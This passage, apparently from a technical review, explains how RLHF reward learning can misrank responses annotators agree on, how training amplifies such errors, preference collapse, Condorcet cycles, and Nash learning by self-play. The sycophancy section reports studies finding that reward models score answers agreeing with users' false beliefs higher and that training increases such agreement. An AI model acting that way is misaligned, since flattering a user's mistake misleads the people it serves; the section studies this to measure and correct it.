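Adding the near-copies a', b' and c' changes the weights on detail and clarity slightly, from (0.47, 0) to (0.42, 0.09). The reward would rank c' above c only if the weight on clarity were more than twice the weight on detail. The best weights on that boundary, about (0.22, 0.44), give a total loss of 9.83 over the fifteen pairs, compared with 9.80 for the fitted weights. They reduce the loss on the unanimous pair by 0.02 but increase the combined loss on the other fourteen by 0.05.

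With free scores, the same preferences instead put c' well above c, because in an equal pool c' wins 47% of its comparisons and c wins 27%. But c' ties with b', although two thirds of annotators prefer b' to c'. Free scores therefore satisfy unanimity in this example but still miss the majority ranking.

Ranking c and c' wrongly can matter even though they are almost identical, because in a linear model an error on a small difference carries over to larger differences in the same direction. Suppose the trained model later writes a response with features (−2, 1), which differs from c in the same direction as c' but by twenty times as much. Every annotator prefers this response to c, but the reward model gives it a reward of −0.76 and predicts that only 32% of annotators would choose it over c.

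### Why the loss sacrifices the unanimous pair

Hollender and Kraiczy attribute the failure to a limited budget. Their example has a single annotator, with weights (ε, 1), and three responses, a = (1, 0), b = (0, 0) and c = (−δ, δ). Because ε is between 0 and 1 and δ is much smaller than ε, the annotator ranks a first, c second and b last.

Hollender and Kraiczy require the weight vector to have length 1. Without this limit, the reward model could copy the annotator's weights and scale them up until the loss was almost zero. With it, the comparisons of a with b and of a with c affect the loss most, because those responses are far apart and the weights can give them very different scores. The comparison of b with c has a loss close to ln 2 whatever the weights are. The loss is therefore lowest when nearly all the weight is on the first feature. With ε = 0.5 and δ = 0.1, the best weights are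 about (1.00, 0.06), and c scores −0.09, below b.

Developers don't usually fix the length of the weight vector, but disagreement between annotators limits it in a similar way. When some annotators choose y and others choose y', a large gap between the two scores raises the loss, whichever response scores higher. Training therefore uses the limited weights to fit the differences that are largest or most common in the data. In the example of the six responses, c and c' are 0.11 apart, while any two responses that aren't an original and its near-copy are at least 0.9 apart.

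### More flexible reward models

Hollender and Kraiczy allowed the reward to be a polynomial of the features while keeping each annotator's preferences linear in them. They proved that unanimity and majority consistency can still fail for polynomials of any fixed degree.

In their construction, two thirds of annotators prefer whichever response has more of the first feature, x, and one third prefer whichever has more of the second, y. Most of the responses lie on parallel lines along which y falls by two units for every unit that x rises. On those lines the score −x − y rises with x, so it agrees with the majority. The researchers space the responses so that this score fits the comparisons as well as scoring each response separately could, and they include enough responses that no other polynomial of the same degree fits equally well. Then they add a response with slightly more of both features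 than the one at the origin. Every annotator prefers the new response, but −x − y scores it lower, and the fitted polynomial stays close enough to −x − y to make the same mistake.

For polynomials of degree d, the construction needs d(d + 1) + 2 responses, which is 8 for quadratics and 112 for degree 10. For any given set of responses, a polynomial of high enough degree can give the responses any scores, so the reward no longer ranks a response below one that every annotator likes less. The theorem shows only that no fixed degree rules out such a ranking for every set of responses.

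They proved a similar result for small neural networks with one hidden layer of any fixed width of at least two units, if the parameters have an upper limit. Here too the number of responses grows with the size of the network, roughly as the cube of its width, and the result does not cover majority consistency.

### Changing the comparisons

The budget explanation suggests that it would help to collect comparisons that represent all kinds of difference equally. Hollender and Kraiczy proved that, under some further assumptions, a linear reward satisfies unanimity if the differences between compared responses all have the same length and are spread uniformly over all directions.

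For the Bradley–Terry loss, a short calculation gives the reason. With such comparisons, the best-fitting weights point along the average of the annotators' weight vectors, after rescaling each vector to length 1. If every annotator prefers y to y', every vector in the average favours y, and so does the average. For the annotators who judged the six responses, the average is

2/3 × (0.24, 0.97) + 1/3 × (−1, 0) = (−0.17, 0.65)

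These weights rank c' above c, as every annotator does. But because the weight on detail is now negative, they also rank b above a, even though two thirds of annotators prefer a. Majority consistency still fails, as Hollender and Kraiczy found can happen in general.

A developer could not easily produce such data, because a language model's features have hundreds or thousands of dimensions and its responses differ much more in some directions than in others. Hollender and Kraiczy use the theorem to motivate selecting or reweighting comparisons, and did not test it on a real dataset.

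### Changing the rule

Taking a majority vote on each pair before fitting helps against Borda reversals, but it doesn't guarantee unanimity when the reward is linear. *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* proves that a linear reward fitted to majority votes satisfies majority consistency. It also proves that any linear rule that uses only the majority's choice on each pair must sometimes rank a response below one that every annotator likes less.

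The proof of the second result uses nine responses, four features and five annotators. One response, c*, has the value 0.2 on every feature. Each of the other eight has a single non-zero feature, equal to 1 or −1. Whatever the weights, c* scores at most 0.8 times the largest weight in absolute size, and one of the eight always scores exactly that largest weight. So some response must rank above c*, although a majority of annotators prefers c* to each of the others. For each response that could rank above c*, the paper lists five annotators who produce the same majorities and all prefer c* to that response. A rule that uses only majorities gets the same input from each of these sets of annotators, so it gives the same ranking for all of them, including the set that unanimously prefers c* to a response ranked above it.

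The paper therefore proposes a rule called leximax Copeland subject to Pareto optimality (LCPO), which fills the ranking from the top. For each position, it goes through the remaining responses in order of how many majority contests they win, as the Copeland rule would. It picks the first one that some set of weights can put there while keeping the positions already filled and ranking every unanimous pair correctly. For the six responses above, it returns the majority ranking, with c' above c.

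LCPO satisfies unanimity and majority consistency. It also ranks first any response that a majority of annotators rank first, and the top response stays first if an annotator moves it up. But it violates separability, which requires that if two groups' data each produce the same ranking, their combined data produce it too. A developer could therefore collect a second batch of comparisons that produces the same ranking as the first, combine the two, and get a different ranking.

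Each check is a linear program, a standard optimisation problem that computers solve quickly, but the number of checks grows with the square of the number of responses and could reach about two million for 2,000 responses. The rule also ranks responses without determining the gaps between their scores, since many sets of weights produce the same order. RLHF uses those gaps, so a developer would still have to choose among the weights.

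LCPO also assumes that each annotator's ranking comes from some set of weights on the model's features. Nasipuri and colleagues object that nobody can check this without collecting full rankings, and that if no weights can satisfy all the unanimous preferences at once, LCPO cannot fill even the first position. They add a correction to each response's linear score and find the smallest total correction that puts every unanimous pair in the right order, together with as many majority preferences as can be consistent with each other. This always has a solution. The corrections exist only for responses in the data, so new responses are scored by the weights alone. A second version therefore also penalises the weights for each pair they fail to order correctly without the corrections.

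They tested this on human rankings from the Habermas Machine dataset, in which groups of five people each ranked four statements that a language model had written on a topic under discussion. The features for each statement were 768 numbers from a public text-embedding model. In samples of 500 groups, a linear reward fitted with the Bradley–Terry loss reversed 2.24% of the pairs on which all five people agreed and 22.71% of the pairs on which only a majority agreed. The weights from their second method reversed 0.44% of the unanimous pairs and 1.72% of the majority pairs.

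Borda reversals cannot explain the 2.24%, since the Borda order respects unanimity. The features are not the main cause either, because other weights on the same features made a fifth as many of these errors. This suggests that the loss can lead a model to misrank pairs on which all annotators agree, in real preferences as well as constructed ones. But Nasipuri and colleagues counted errors on the same rankings they used for fitting, and weights that match those rankings closely may do no better on new ones. The text-embedding model was also not trained to predict preferences.

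### Do richer features solve the problem?

With enough features, a linear reward can score each response independently of the others, so it does not rank a response below one that every annotator likes less. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* argues that richer features also let the reward model distinguish more responses, which exposes it to more preferences that no set of scores can match.

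The paper separates two sources of error. Suppose the features give two responses identical values. The reward model must score them equally, and the best it can do is to predict the average of their preference shares. The excess loss, meaning the loss beyond that of a predictor that knows every true share, is then

average KL(true share, averaged share) + average KL(averaged share, predicted share)

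The first term, the embedding loss, measures the information that the features discard. The second, the agreement cost, measures how far the remaining shares are from any that a single score per response could produce.

In the paper's example, two thirds of annotators prefer y1 to y2, two thirds prefer y2 to y3 and two thirds prefer y3 to y1. If the model has only one feature, which cannot distinguish y1 from y3, every averaged share is 50%, so equal scores match all the shares and the whole error is embedding loss. A second feature separates all three responses, but the preferences then form a cycle, so the best scores are still equal and the whole error is agreement cost. In both cases the error is 0.057 for each comparison between different responses, so the second feature only moves it from embedding loss to agreement cost.

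The paper proves that, if each added feature only makes finer distinctions, a lower bound on the embedding loss falls as features are added and a lower bound on the agreement cost rises. It proves a similar result for DPO. In experiments on synthetic preferences, joke ratings, sushi rankings and judgements of chatbot conversations from the MT-Bench benchmark, the embedding loss fell and the agreement cost rose as the number of dimensions increased. Their total was often lowest at an intermediate number of dimensions.

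Adding a feature cannot raise a model's lowest possible total loss if the model can use any function of its features, because it can ignore the new one. Where the measured total rose, something else must have contributed, such as an incomplete fit, a limit on the allowed scores or new dimensions that did not simply refine the old ones. The two terms trade off, but this is no reason to expect a well-fitted reward model with fewer features to predict preferences better.

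### Networks that learn their features

Most developers train all the language model's layers on the comparisons instead of freezing them, so the features change along with the final weights. Halpern and colleagues describe the linear model as a convenient special case of a broader problem, in which any limit on the reward model prevents it from setting each response's score independently.

The linear analysis still applies to part of such a network, because the final layer usually computes a weighted total of the features below it. If training reaches a minimum of the loss, the final weights must minimise the loss for the features that the network has learned, just as in the linear model. But training has adjusted these features to reduce the loss, whereas the theorists chose theirs to cause a failure. If the network had a small loss on a pair that every annotator ranked the same way, it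 could learn a new feature that separates the two responses without worsening its fit to the other comparisons.

The theorem on small networks leaves open whether real reward models can violate unanimity, because it assumes more responses than parameters. Real reward models have billions of parameters and are typically trained on only tens or hundreds of thousands of comparisons. They have enough capacity to score each training response almost independently, which would restore unanimity on those responses. However, developers usually stop training well before that point so that the model generalises. InstructGPT's reward models, for example, failed to match many of the choices made by the annotators they were trained on.

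A high-capacity reward model can also misrank new responses, which the trained language model produces in large numbers. It may not have learned to reward a quality that every annotator likes if the responses in the training comparisons rarely differ in that quality, or differ only slightly.

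## How does training turn a small scoring error into a large change in output?

Training on the reward model's scores multiplies the probability of each response by a factor that grows exponentially with its score. If the reward model scores a response slightly higher than one people prefer, training can therefore change most of what the language model writes. Even correct scores can make minority answers disappear.

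### The optimised policy

Suppose that training can set the probability of every response freely. For each prompt, it looks for the probabilities that make average reward, minus the KL penalty, as high as possible. The solution is

new probability of y = base probability of y × exp(t × r(y)) / Z

where t is the tilt strength. Z is the sum of base probability × exp(t × r) over all responses, and dividing by it makes the new probabilities add up to 1.

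To prove this, rearrange the formula to give the reward:

r(y) = (1/t) × [ln(new probability of y / base probability of y) + ln Z]

For any candidate model, substituting this into the objective gives

(1/t) × ln Z − (1/t) × KL(candidate, solution)

The candidate affects only the second term, and KL divergence is never negative, so no candidate does better than the solution. Real training algorithms adjust a network's parameters in small steps and only approximate this solution.

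When comparing two responses, Z cancels:

new odds of y against y' = base odds × exp(t × (r(y) − r(y')))

Halpern and colleagues point out that the order of the scores determines how much each response's probability grows relative to the base policy, so a response can have the highest score and still be rare.

### An 80% share that falls to 1%

Suppose 60% of annotators prefer type 1 responses to type 2, and the base policy writes type 1 responses 80% of the time. When two similar type 1 responses split the vote in a slate of three, type 2 can score ln(4/3), or 0.29, above type 1. The odds of type 1 start at 4 to 1, and training multiplies them by (3/4)^t. If the scores were correct, type 1 would be ahead by ln(3/2), and training would multiply its odds by (3/2)^t.

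| Tilt strength | Type 1's share, wrong scores | Type 1's share, correct scores | Annotators who get the type they like, wrong scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (base policy) | 80% | 80% | 56% |
| 1 | 75% | 86% | 55% |
| 5 | 49% | 97% | 50% |
| 10 | 18% | 99.6% | 44% |
| 20 | 1% | 99.99% | 40% |

At a tilt strength of 1, the wrong scores lower type 1's share by only five percentage points. Type 1 loses its majority at about 4.8, where (4/3)^t reaches 4, and almost disappears at 20, although the score gap is 0.29 in every row. High tilt strengths also create a separate risk of over-optimisation, in which the model drifts towards unfamiliar answers that the reward model overrates.

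The same multiplication magnifies failures of unanimity. In the example with six responses and two features, every annotator prefers a new response to c, but the reward model scores the new response −0.76 and c 0. At a tilt strength of 10, training divides the new response's odds relative to c by e^7.6, or about 2,000.

Developers can also use a reward model without training on it. In best-of-N sampling, the base policy writes N answers and the system returns the one with the highest score. Only the order of the scores matters, so a gap of 0.001 has the same effect as a gap of 0.29. If every type-2 answer scores above every type-1 answer, the system returns type 1 only when all N answers are type 1. With the same base policy, this happens 41% of the time when N is 4 and 11% when N is 10.

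### A penalty that fades as the data grow

In the objective that Xu and colleagues use, the tilt strength is the number of comparisons divided by a constant β. Their simulations set β to 1, so the tilt strength equals the number of comparisons. If the fitted gap is 0.29, type 1's share would be 1% with 20 comparisons, as in the last row of the table, and about 10^−99 with 800.

This rule makes sense if the model of how people choose is correct. More comparisons then make the scores more reliable, which justifies moving further from the base policy. If the model is wrong, more comparisons don't correct the scores, but the rule still weakens the penalty that limits their effect. Developers who keep the tilt strength the same for any dataset size avoid a complete takeover, and the output settles at one of the shares in the table.

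### Why direct preference optimization makes the same error

Direct preference optimization (DPO) has no separate reward model to go wrong, but it uses the optimised-policy formula in reverse. Solving the formula for the score gap gives

r(y) − r(y') = (1/t) × [ln(new probability of y / base probability of y) − ln(new probability of y' / base probability of y')]

Every language model therefore implies a score gap for each pair of responses. DPO puts these gaps into the Bradley–Terry loss, or into the logit loss for larger slates, and adjusts the language model until the gaps fit the annotators' choices. The loss is the same function of the gaps as before, so the same gaps minimise it. For the slates of three, the best fit still puts type 2 ahead by ln(4/3), and the language model has this gap only if it writes type 1 as often as the table shows.

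Xu and colleagues proved that DPO fails under the same condition as ordinary reward learning. They say that other methods in DPO's wider family have the same problem when slates have more than two responses.

The equivalence assumes that the language model can represent any set of probabilities and that training reaches the minimum of the loss. Raheja and Pochhi note that DPO enforces the KL penalty only at the optimum, so the penalty does not constrain the model earlier in training, and that the implied reward is unreliable for responses the base policy almost never produces. A real DPO run can therefore end with a larger or smaller error than the formula predicts.

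### Preference collapse

Suppose the base policy writes two types of answer equally often, 60% of annotators prefer type 1, and the reward model correctly scores type 1 higher by ln(3/2). At a tilt strength of 1, the trained model writes type 1 60% of the time, which matches the annotators. This share rises to 88% at a strength of 5, 98% at 10, and 99.97% at 20.

*On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* (Xiao, Li and colleagues, 2024) uses the term "preference collapse" for the extreme case, in which minority preferences have virtually no effect on the model's output. It points out that without a KL penalty, the model would always give the response the majority prefers, even if that majority were only 51%.

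A tilt strength of 1 matches the 60% of annotators who prefer type 1 only if the base policy writes both answers equally often. If the base policy writes type 1 99% of the time, the trained model writes it 99.3% of the time. If the base policy writes it 1% of the time, the trained model writes it only 1.5% of the time. Xiao and colleagues show that replacing the KL divergence with other measures from the same family, called f-divergences, does not fix this, because the base policy is still in the formula.

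In collapse, unlike in a reversal, the scores rank the responses in the right order. Whether collapse is a fault depends on the question. If 60% of annotators pick the correct answer to a factual question, few people would want a model that gives the wrong answer 40% of the time. Xiao and colleagues call for the output to match people's preferences only when a prompt has no single correct answer.

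### Preference matching

Their remedy, preference matching, replaces the KL penalty with a bonus for variety. The model maximises

average reward + entropy

where entropy is the average of −ln(probability of the response), which is higher when the model spreads its output over more responses. The solution is

new probability of y = exp(r(y)) / sum of exp(r) over all responses

The team proved that entropy is the only regulariser with this solution, apart from added terms that do not affect the optimum. With two possible responses and a correct reward, the model reproduces the 60/40 split whatever the base policy is. Preference matching also limits the damage from a wrong reward. If the reward wrongly scores type 2 higher by ln(4/3), type 1 still makes up about 43% of the output.

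But preference matching has the same target as inclusive learning, so it has the same weakness of giving a larger share of the output to ideas that can be worded in more ways.

Xiao and colleagues ran into a form of this problem when their first version of preference matching produced text that did not read like natural language. Perplexity is low when a model gives each successive token of its text a high probability. For OPT-1.3B, a small open model from Meta, it was 2,344 with preference matching and about 7 with ordinary RLHF. They suggest this happened because meaningless strings vastly outnumber meaningful ones, and the reward model does not score the meaningless ones reliably.

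They therefore built a conditional version, which applies the entropy bonus to text whose probability under the base policy is above a threshold and the KL penalty to the rest. They trained OPT-1.3B and Llama-2-7B on a public set of 112,000 comparisons. For each test prompt they drew two responses, calculated how likely the language model was to write one rather than the other, and compared this with the share of preferences the reward model predicted for that response. The conditional version reduced the gap, measured as a KL divergence, from 2.23 under ordinary RLHF to 1.57 for Llama-2-7B, and from 1.16 to 0.68 for OPT-1.3B.

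The match is still poor. The divergence would be 1.57 if the language model always wrote the first response and the reward model predicted that 21% of annotators would choose it. The OPT figure also comes from a run that multiplied the scores by 10, which turns a predicted 60/40 split into a target of 98/2. The team argues that rescaled scores may be closer to the true reward. With unscaled scores, the best result for OPT was a fall in divergence from 1.17 to 0.89.

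Answers also became much longer, averaging 254 tokens in the Llama-2-7B run with a divergence of 1.57, compared with 108 for ordinary RLHF. Xu and colleagues predicted that inclusive learning would favour long answers. This method has the same target, which suggests the same cause, though Xiao and colleagues did not test it. Entropy fell from 1.05 to 0.79, although the method rewards higher entropy.

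Response length also complicates the measurement. The probability of an exact text shrinks with every token, so a model can seem to strongly favour one response in a pair just because the other is longer. The team suspects that this is why the base policy's relative probabilities were so often close to 0 or 1. The experiments therefore don't show how often the trained models expressed each opinion.

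### Sycophancy

Training also amplifies biases in the annotators' choices, because the optimised-policy formula favours any trait that goes with higher scores. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, apply it to a model's tendency to agree with a user's mistaken belief. Let p be the share of the base policy's answers that agree with the user, m1 the average of exp(t × r) among those answers, and m0 the average among answers that correct the user. After training, the share that agree is

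p × m1 / (p × m1 + (1 − p) × m0)

so sycophancy rises exactly when m1 is greater than m0. At low tilt strengths, this happens when agreeing answers have the higher average score. At high tilt strengths, a few outliers can decide the result. Suppose that p is 50%, every agreeing answer scores 1, and the correcting answers score 0 except for one in a hundred, which scores 3. The share that agree rises to 70% at a tilt strength of 1, but falls to 20% at 3.

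If the Bradley–Terry model holds, the gap in average score between agreeing and correcting answers equals the average log-odds that annotators choose the agreeing one. The bias then comes from the annotators, and training amplifies it. If the Bradley–Terry model is false, the score gap and the average log-odds can have opposite signs. Shapira and colleagues constructed a case with four responses in which the average log-odds favour agreement by 0.32, but agreeing answers score 0.07 lower on average. One agreeing answer beats one correcting answer 98% of the time, which raises the average log-odds a lot. But the fitted scores match overall win rates, and agreeing answers win only 48% of their comparisons with correcting ones.

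The team then tested real reward models on factual questions in which the user suggests an answer or challenges the model's first reply. In one, the user asks whether muscle turns into fat without exercise and guesses that it does. For each prompt, the team had a language model write 64 answers that support the user and 64 that put accuracy first, then scored all the answers with three public reward models that had learned from human comparisons. On roughly 30–40% of prompts, the supportive answers had the higher average score.

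These gaps predicted how best-of-N sampling changed a separate model's answers. As N grew, sycophancy rose on prompts where supportive answers scored higher and fell on prompts where corrections scored higher. One Llama 3 model was also more sycophantic after reinforcement learning than before it.

The 30–40% figure is a rough estimate. Shapira and colleagues acknowledge that their instructions may have made the supportive answers more encouraging in tone, and they did not control for length or sentiment. In one of their prompt templates, the user suggests the correct answer, so agreement there would not be a fault. They also measured the reward models' scores, not the annotators' choices behind them. Sharma and colleagues (2024) did find that annotators tend to prefer responses that match the user's beliefs, even after controlling for truthfulness and other qualities.

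Shapira and colleagues suspect that this bias is strongest when the person who wrote the prompt also judges the answers, because that person may share the mistake. They have not tested this. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) applies similar reasoning to shifts in the annotators' state and proposes an audit to detect them.

Shapira and colleagues propose subtracting a penalty from the score of any answer that agrees with a false belief. The smallest penalty that stops training from increasing sycophancy is (1/t) × ln(m1/m0), or zero if m1 is no greater than m0. If every agreeing answer scores 0.29 above every correcting one, the penalty is 0.29 at any tilt strength. They prove that, of all models no more sycophantic than the base policy, the one trained with this penalty is closest to the model that ordinary training produces.

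They did not train a model with the penalty, but they cite Papadatos and Freedman (2024), who reduced sycophancy under best-of-N sampling by subtracting a similar signal. The penalty needs a reliable detector of agreement, and training may exploit the detector's mistakes. Developers must also know which trait to penalise, so the penalty cannot correct a reversal they have not noticed.

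## What happens when majority preferences run in a circle?

No set of scores can reproduce majority preferences that run in a circle. Voting theorists call such a circle a Condorcet cycle, after the Marquis de Condorcet, who described it in 1785. *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (Liu, Long and colleagues, 2025) proves that, leaving ties aside, if there is no cycle, some set of scores reproduces every majority preference. Bradley–Terry fitting may still pick a different set. The paper also shows that any longer cycle includes three responses that themselves form a cycle.

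### Three annotators and three responses

Suppose that one annotator ranks three responses A, B, C from best to worst, another ranks them B, C, A, and a third ranks them C, A, B. Each annotator is consistent, but two of the three prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. Whichever response scores highest, two thirds of the annotators prefer some other response to it. Of the six possible rankings without ties, three reverse one majority preference and the other three reverse two. A reward model can avoid reversing any majority preference only by giving all three responses the same score.

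Fitting gives A, B and C equal scores if the comparison pool contains equal amounts of each. Suppose instead that the base policy writes A 50% of the time, B 30% and C 20%. The table counts a response's comparison with itself as a tie.

| Response | Beats A | Beats B | Beats C | Borda score | Fitted score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 67% | 33% | 0.52 | 0 |
| B | 33% | – | 67% | 0.45 | −0.27 |
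| C | 67% | 33% | – | 0.53 | 0.07 |

The reward model ranks C first and B last. It predicts that 58% of annotators would choose C over B, but only 33% do.

The annotators treat the three responses symmetrically, so the order can come only from the pool. For this cycle, a response's Borda score is

1/2 + (pool share of the response it beats − pool share of the response that beats it) / 6

C scores highest because it beats A, the most common response. If the base policy wrote B half the time and C 30% of the time, A would score highest because it beats B. Taking a majority vote on each pair before fitting does not help. Each response still wins one contest and loses one, so the ranking still depends on how often the base policy writes each response.

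### How likely is a cycle?

The chance of a cycle depends on how annotators' rankings vary. Theorists usually start by assuming that each annotator draws a ranking at random, with every order equally likely. With three responses and three annotators, 12 of the 216 possible combinations of rankings form a cycle, or 5.6%. Adding annotators raises the chance, but never above about 8.8%. Liu and colleagues instead assumed that every possible division of a population among the six rankings is equally likely, and found cycles in about 6% of cases.

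The number of responses matters much more. Liu and colleagues prove that, with three or more annotators, the chance of at least one cycle approaches 100% exponentially fast as the number of responses grows. For example, 300 responses can form 100 separate groups of three. If rankings are random, each group independently has a 17/18 chance of containing no cycle, so the chance that none of the groups contains one is (17/18)^100, or 0.3%. The chance of no cycle among all 300 responses is even smaller, because cycles can also mix responses from different groups. With 30 responses, the same argument gives at least a 43% chance of a cycle.

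Liu and colleagues acknowledge that assuming all rankings are equally likely can be unrealistic, so they extend the theorem to the Luce model. This model gives each response a weight and builds rankings one pick at a time, as the Plackett–Luce model does. The weights must stay within fixed limits, so no response can be overwhelmingly better than the rest.

The cycles in this extension occur in a small panel drawn from the population, not in the population itself. Under the Luce model, the share of the population that prefers y to y' is the weight of y divided by the sum of the two weights. This is the Bradley–Terry formula, with the logarithm of the weight as the score, so if the weights differ, the population has no cycles and a single reward model fits it exactly. A small panel's majority often differs from the population's by chance. If two thirds of the population prefer y to y', a random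 panel of three has the opposite majority 26% of the time. Liu and colleagues conclude that models trained with RLHF will fail to represent human preferences effectively, but their proof supports this only for the preferences of a fixed panel over a very large set of responses.

Majority preferences form a cycle when annotators' disagreements have a particular structure. Of the simulated annotators who judged descriptions of Paris, 70% preferred romance to art, 70% preferred art to food, and 60% preferred food to romance. Cycles do not arise if annotators differ only in how long they like answers to be, and each prefers whichever answer is closer to their ideal length. The economist Duncan Black showed in the 1940s that majority preferences then form a consistent order. Cycles therefore need annotators who weigh several qualities differently. Liu and colleagues cite a 2001 study by Peter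 Kurrild-Klitgaard that found a cycle in real data.

### Choosing a lottery instead of a winner

Every response in a cycle loses to another, so one alternative is to choose a mixture of responses. A maximal lottery is a probability distribution over responses that no other distribution beats. This means that if we draw one response from the lottery and one from any other distribution, on average at least half of people prefer the lottery's response.

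For the three annotators, the maximal lottery chooses A, B and C with probability one third each. Against an opponent that always writes A, it ties when it draws A, wins 33% of the time when it draws B and wins 67% of the time when it draws C, for an average of 50%. It also averages 50% against an opponent that always writes B or one that always writes C. A model that always wrote A would win only 33% of the time against one that always wrote C.

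If the majorities in a three-way cycle differ in size, the lottery gives each response a probability proportional to the margin between the other two. For the Paris annotators, the margins are 40 percentage points for romance over art, 40 for art over food and 20 for food over romance. The lottery therefore gives romance 40%, food 40% and art 20%. These probabilities differ from the shares of annotators who like each topic best, which are 40% for romance and 30% each for food and art. If food's lead over romance grew, the lottery would give art a higher probability, even if nobody's opinion of art had changed.

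When a response beats every other by majority, the maximal lottery gives it all the probability, as it does for blue in the colour example. This holds even when the other responses form a cycle. In an example from Liu and colleagues, three responses form a cycle, and a fourth gets all the probability because it beats them with majorities of 53%, 52% and 51%. In another of their examples, all four responses form a single cycle, and the lottery still gives one of them no probability.

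A response that most people prefer to every other possible response must be rare. Maura-Rivero and colleagues suggest considering instead the smallest group of responses in which each one beats every response outside the group. For a prompt asking for a summary of the French Revolution, this might be a collection of good summaries that beat all the weaker ones but not one another. Liu and colleagues prove that the lottery gives no probability to any response outside the group.

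### Nash learning from human feedback

Rémi Munos and colleagues at Google DeepMind introduced Nash learning from human feedback in 2023 to train language models without a reward model. It is named after the Nash equilibrium, a situation in a game where no player can gain by changing strategy alone.

1. Developers train a preference model on annotators' comparisons. It reads a prompt with two responses and outputs the probability that a person prefers the first. Since it does not compute a separate score for each response, it can represent a cycle.

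2. They set up a game between two language models that answer the same prompt. Each model's payoff is the probability that its answer is preferred.

3. They look for a model that does as well as possible against its worst opponent. The two players have the same options, so the best model wins at least half the time against anyone.

4. They charge each player a KL penalty for moving away from the base policy, as in RLHF.

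Without the penalty, and with a fixed set of responses to each prompt, Halpern and colleagues note that the solution is the maximal lottery. Maura-Rivero and colleagues prove that this still holds when some annotators are indifferent, provided that those annotators choose at random. With the penalty, the solution satisfies

new probability of y = base probability of y × exp(t × W(y)) / Z

where W(y) is the probability that y beats a response drawn from the new model itself. This is the optimised-policy formula from RLHF with a win rate in place of the fixed score. The Borda score is also a win rate, but against the original comparison pool. Ordinary RLHF therefore favours whatever does best against the base policy's answers, whereas Nash learning favours whatever does best against the answers that the trained model gives.

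The table shows the difference for the three annotators and a base policy that produces A 50% of the time, B 30% and C 20%. The RLHF scores come from a single round of comparisons between the base policy's responses. Nash learning uses four times the tilt strength because, near an even split, the win rate changes only a quarter as much as the score.

| Tilt strength for RLHF | RLHF: A, B, C | Nash learning: A, B, C |
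|---|---|---|
| 0 (base policy) | 50%, 30%, 20% | 50%, 30%, 20% |
| 1 | 53%, 24%, 23% | 51%, 25%, 24% |
| 10 | 55%, 2%, 43% | 36%, 29%, 35% |
| 50 | 8%, 0%, 92% | 34%, 32%, 34% |

RLHF and Nash learning barely differ when the tilt is weak. When it is strong, RLHF moves towards always writing C, while Nash learning moves towards writing each of the three responses a third of the time.

### Training by self-play

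A language model has too many possible answers for anyone to solve this game directly, so developers use self-play, in which the model competes against its own answers. They need only one model because the game is symmetric. Maura-Rivero and colleagues use Self-Play Preference Optimization, an algorithm by Gokul Swamy and colleagues. In each round, the current model writes several answers to a prompt, and each answer's reward is the average probability that it beats the others. A standard reinforcement-learning step then makes the high-reward answers more likely, and the next round starts from the updated model.

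Suppose the model writes four answers to one prompt, two of type A, one of type B and one of type C, and each answer's reward is its average win rate against the other three. Each A ties with the other A, beats B 67% of the time and beats C 33% of the time, so its reward is 0.50. B gets 0.44 because it usually beats C but usually loses to both copies of A. C gets 0.56 because it usually loses to B but usually beats both copies of A. The update makes C more common, which lowers A's win rate in the next round and raises B's. A fixed reward model does not adjust its scores in this way when the mix of answers changes.

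The correction can overshoot. Suppose that in each round the developer replaces the model with the best reply to its previous version, subject to the KL penalty. At a tilt strength of 40, the model in the table's third row would write C 98% of the time after two rounds, B 99.9% after three, A 99.9% after four, and then C again. It would keep cycling, although each response's average share over many rounds would be about a third. The algorithm that Maura-Rivero and colleagues describe therefore returns an equal mixture of the models from all the rounds. For a large language model, this would mean storing many copies and picking one at random for each prompt.

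The usual alternative is to take smaller steps. Koriyama and Liang (2026), in *A Markov Chain Approach to Preference Alignment*, explain that methods whose final model provably converges add a second penalty for moving away from the previous round's model. Each update then needs samples from a blend of the base policy and the current model, which raises their probabilities to different powers and multiplies them. Sampling exactly from this blend is hard for text, so developers approximate it. Koriyama and Liang prove that the simple best-reply method converges without the extra penalty if the cyclic part of the preferences, multiplied by the tilt strength, is small enough. For the three annotators, this guarantees convergence at tilt strengths below 6.

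### Experiments with Nash learning

Maura-Rivero and colleagues compared self-play with RLHF on Gemma 2 2B, a small open language model from Google. They prompted the model to name its favourite colour out of red, blue and green. They simulated populations with chosen rankings of the colours and drew 2,048 comparisons from each.

When three equal groups of people had cyclic preferences, the self-play model chose each colour about 33% of the time, while the RLHF model chose green every time in the reported run. The choice of green was arbitrary because the preferences did not favour any colour overall, so small random differences in sampling and training determined which one the RLHF model chose.

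They also tested the five-person population that produces a Borda reversal. When red and blue were the only options, both methods chose blue, the majority's favourite. Adding green made RLHF switch to red, while self-play stayed with blue.

The experiment shows the training can find the lottery when there are three possible answers, but the set-up made this easier than it would be in practice. Self-play took the share of simulated voters who preferred one colour to another directly from the dataset, rather than from a trained preference model. A uniform sample of the three colours also made up a tenth of each training batch, which kept any colour from disappearing. Self-play ran for 30 epochs with batches of 128, compared with 4 epochs and batches of 16 for RLHF. Neither method used a KL penalty, so nothing stopped RLHF from settling on one colour. The RLHF result is therefore an extreme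 case, and the table above suggests an ordinary penalty would leave a less lopsided mixture.

There is less evidence from realistic text. Maura-Rivero and colleagues summarise two studies that trained a T5X language model on the summarisation data released by Stiennon and colleagues, with Google's PaLM 2 as the judge. Munos and colleagues found that preference models agreed with human ratings more often than reward models did, and that Nash learning produced better summaries than an RLHF baseline. Daniele Calandriello and colleagues found that a related online method also beat RLHF. Maura-Rivero and colleagues report the direction of these results but no win rates.

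Neither study, as summarised, shows that cycles explain the improvement. A model that compares two summaries side by side may simply judge them better than one that scores each alone. Zhao and colleagues' ranking model, which compared summaries side by side, had a small advantage over a reward model on comparisons from the same release. Researchers could test whether cycles explain the improvement by finding prompts where annotators' majority preferences form a cycle and checking whether Nash learning's advantage is larger on those prompts than on others.

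### The costs of keeping pairwise preferences

Nash learning needs more computation than RLHF. A reward model scores eight answers in eight passes, but a preference model needs 28 passes to compare every pair, and each pass processes two answers. The amount of computation grows with the square of the number of answers. Developers can compare each answer with only a few others, but the rewards are then noisier.

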